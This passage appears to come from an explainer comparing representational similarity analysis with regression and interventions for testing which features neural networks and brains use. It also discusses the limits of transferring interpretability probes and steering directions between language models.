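Regression does better when the response is a weighted sum of features, because it can estimate the weights. Its lead in the first row is statistically significant over Spearman but not Pearson. RSA does better when the response depends nonlinearly on distances, but only with correlation distance, not Euclidean distance. With shared voxel noise, a third method, pattern component modelling, beat both with 98.4%. It models the noise explicitly.

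RSA was also more sensitive than regression to irrelevant features. Correlated features that have no effect on the response can distort a model's RDM, whereas regression can give them weights near zero. Making these features more strongly correlated lowered RSA's accuracy considerably but hardly affected regression's.

Fitting weights to the features before computing RDMs didn't solve the problem of choosing between models. In one low-noise condition, it raised the true model's score on new stimuli from 0.367 to 0.616, but it also raised the rival's from 0.333 to 0.585. A better fit is therefore not necessarily better evidence for a model. In noisier data, where the choice was harder, the weights never significantly improved the accuracy of the choice and sometimes reduced it.

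Gao and colleagues also compared two explanations of how long people take to recognise 4,026 English words, one based on word frequency and the other on emotional content. Earlier research strongly supports the frequency explanation, and it also did better under every method on the full set. In random samples of 50 words, it did better 99.0% of the time with regression, 98.2% with RSA using Euclidean distance, and 72.8% with RSA using correlation distance. Correlation distance ignores the overall size of a model's features, and that size probably matters for word frequency.

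In all the simulations, one of the two candidates was the true model. When researchers compare language models with a brain, none of the candidates is the true model, so the highest-scoring one is only the closest of those tested. The measure of closeness may also give little weight to the features that matter most.

### Changing the representation to see what happens

An intervention tests directly whether a network uses a feature. A researcher changes the hidden states along the direction that seems to carry the feature, then checks whether the output changes as expected. In the network that output an easy and a hard property, removing the direction for the hard one would barely change the RDM but would leave the network unable to output that property. A researcher can compare two networks by making corresponding changes in both and checking whether their behaviour changes in the same way.

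Lampinen and colleagues agree that interventions provide stronger evidence, but point out two limits. Researchers usually use regression, clustering or similar methods to choose what to change, and these methods favour features with a lot of variance. Researchers may therefore confirm that the network uses the easy feature and never test the hard one. A strong intervention can also override other mechanisms that normally contribute to the same behaviour, which makes the mechanism under study look like the only one.

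They propose describing the network's behaviour as completely as possible and checking which parts of it the known features explain. If removing the easy feature left half the network's answers intact, something else would have to be producing them. This is feasible for a small network with two outputs, but much harder for a language model and harder still for a brain, where precise interventions are rarely possible.

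In principle, a feature could be almost impossible to find. Lampinen and colleagues give the example of homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data without decrypting it. Each step produces another encrypted result, so the representations look meaningless to anyone without the key, even though the computation is systematic. Homomorphic encryption is too slow for most practical uses, which may be one reason to expect simpler representations in brains and trained networks.

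### Moving a tool from one model to another

Interpretability researchers sometimes cite shared geometry as a reason to expect a tool built on one model to work on another. The tool might be a probe that detects whether a model treats a statement as true, or a direction that, when added to a model's hidden states, makes its answers more fearful. The similarities between models in the studies of emotions and truth make this idea attractive.

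A probe trained on one model can't be applied directly to another, even if the two models have a perfect RSA score. The probe assigns a weight to each unit of the first model, and the units of the two models don't correspond one to one. Using the probe on the second model requires fitting a transformation between the models on inputs that both have processed. A high RSA score suggests that a simple transformation might exist, but computing the score doesn't produce that transformation.

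The score also describes the whole set of stimuli, so it can hide disagreement about the one concept a tool usually depends on. Jeong's tables of 21 emotions have 210 distinct cells, of which only 20 involve "afraid". If two models agreed perfectly on the other 190 cells and not at all on these 20, their tables would still correlate at about 0.90, assuming the 20 cells vary about as much as the rest. That is higher than the average of 0.83 among Jeong's five instruct models. Anyone who wants to move a direction for fear from one model to another should therefore check the "afraid" row separately.

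Moving a tool between models is even riskier when it targets a feature with little variance, because the two models could match closely even if one lacked the feature. Bertram and colleagues add that two models may have the same RSA score after one is fine-tuned or pruned (stripped of some of its connections), yet use different internal circuits. This matters most for tools that refer to particular units or connections. Bertram and colleagues didn't test moving such a tool, so their experiments don't show how often it would fail.

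A researcher can test the transfer directly by fitting the transformation on some inputs, applying the first model's probe to the second model on new inputs, and comparing its accuracy with that of a probe trained on the second model from the start. To test a direction meant to change behaviour, the researcher can add it to the second model's hidden states and check whether the answers change as they did in the first model.
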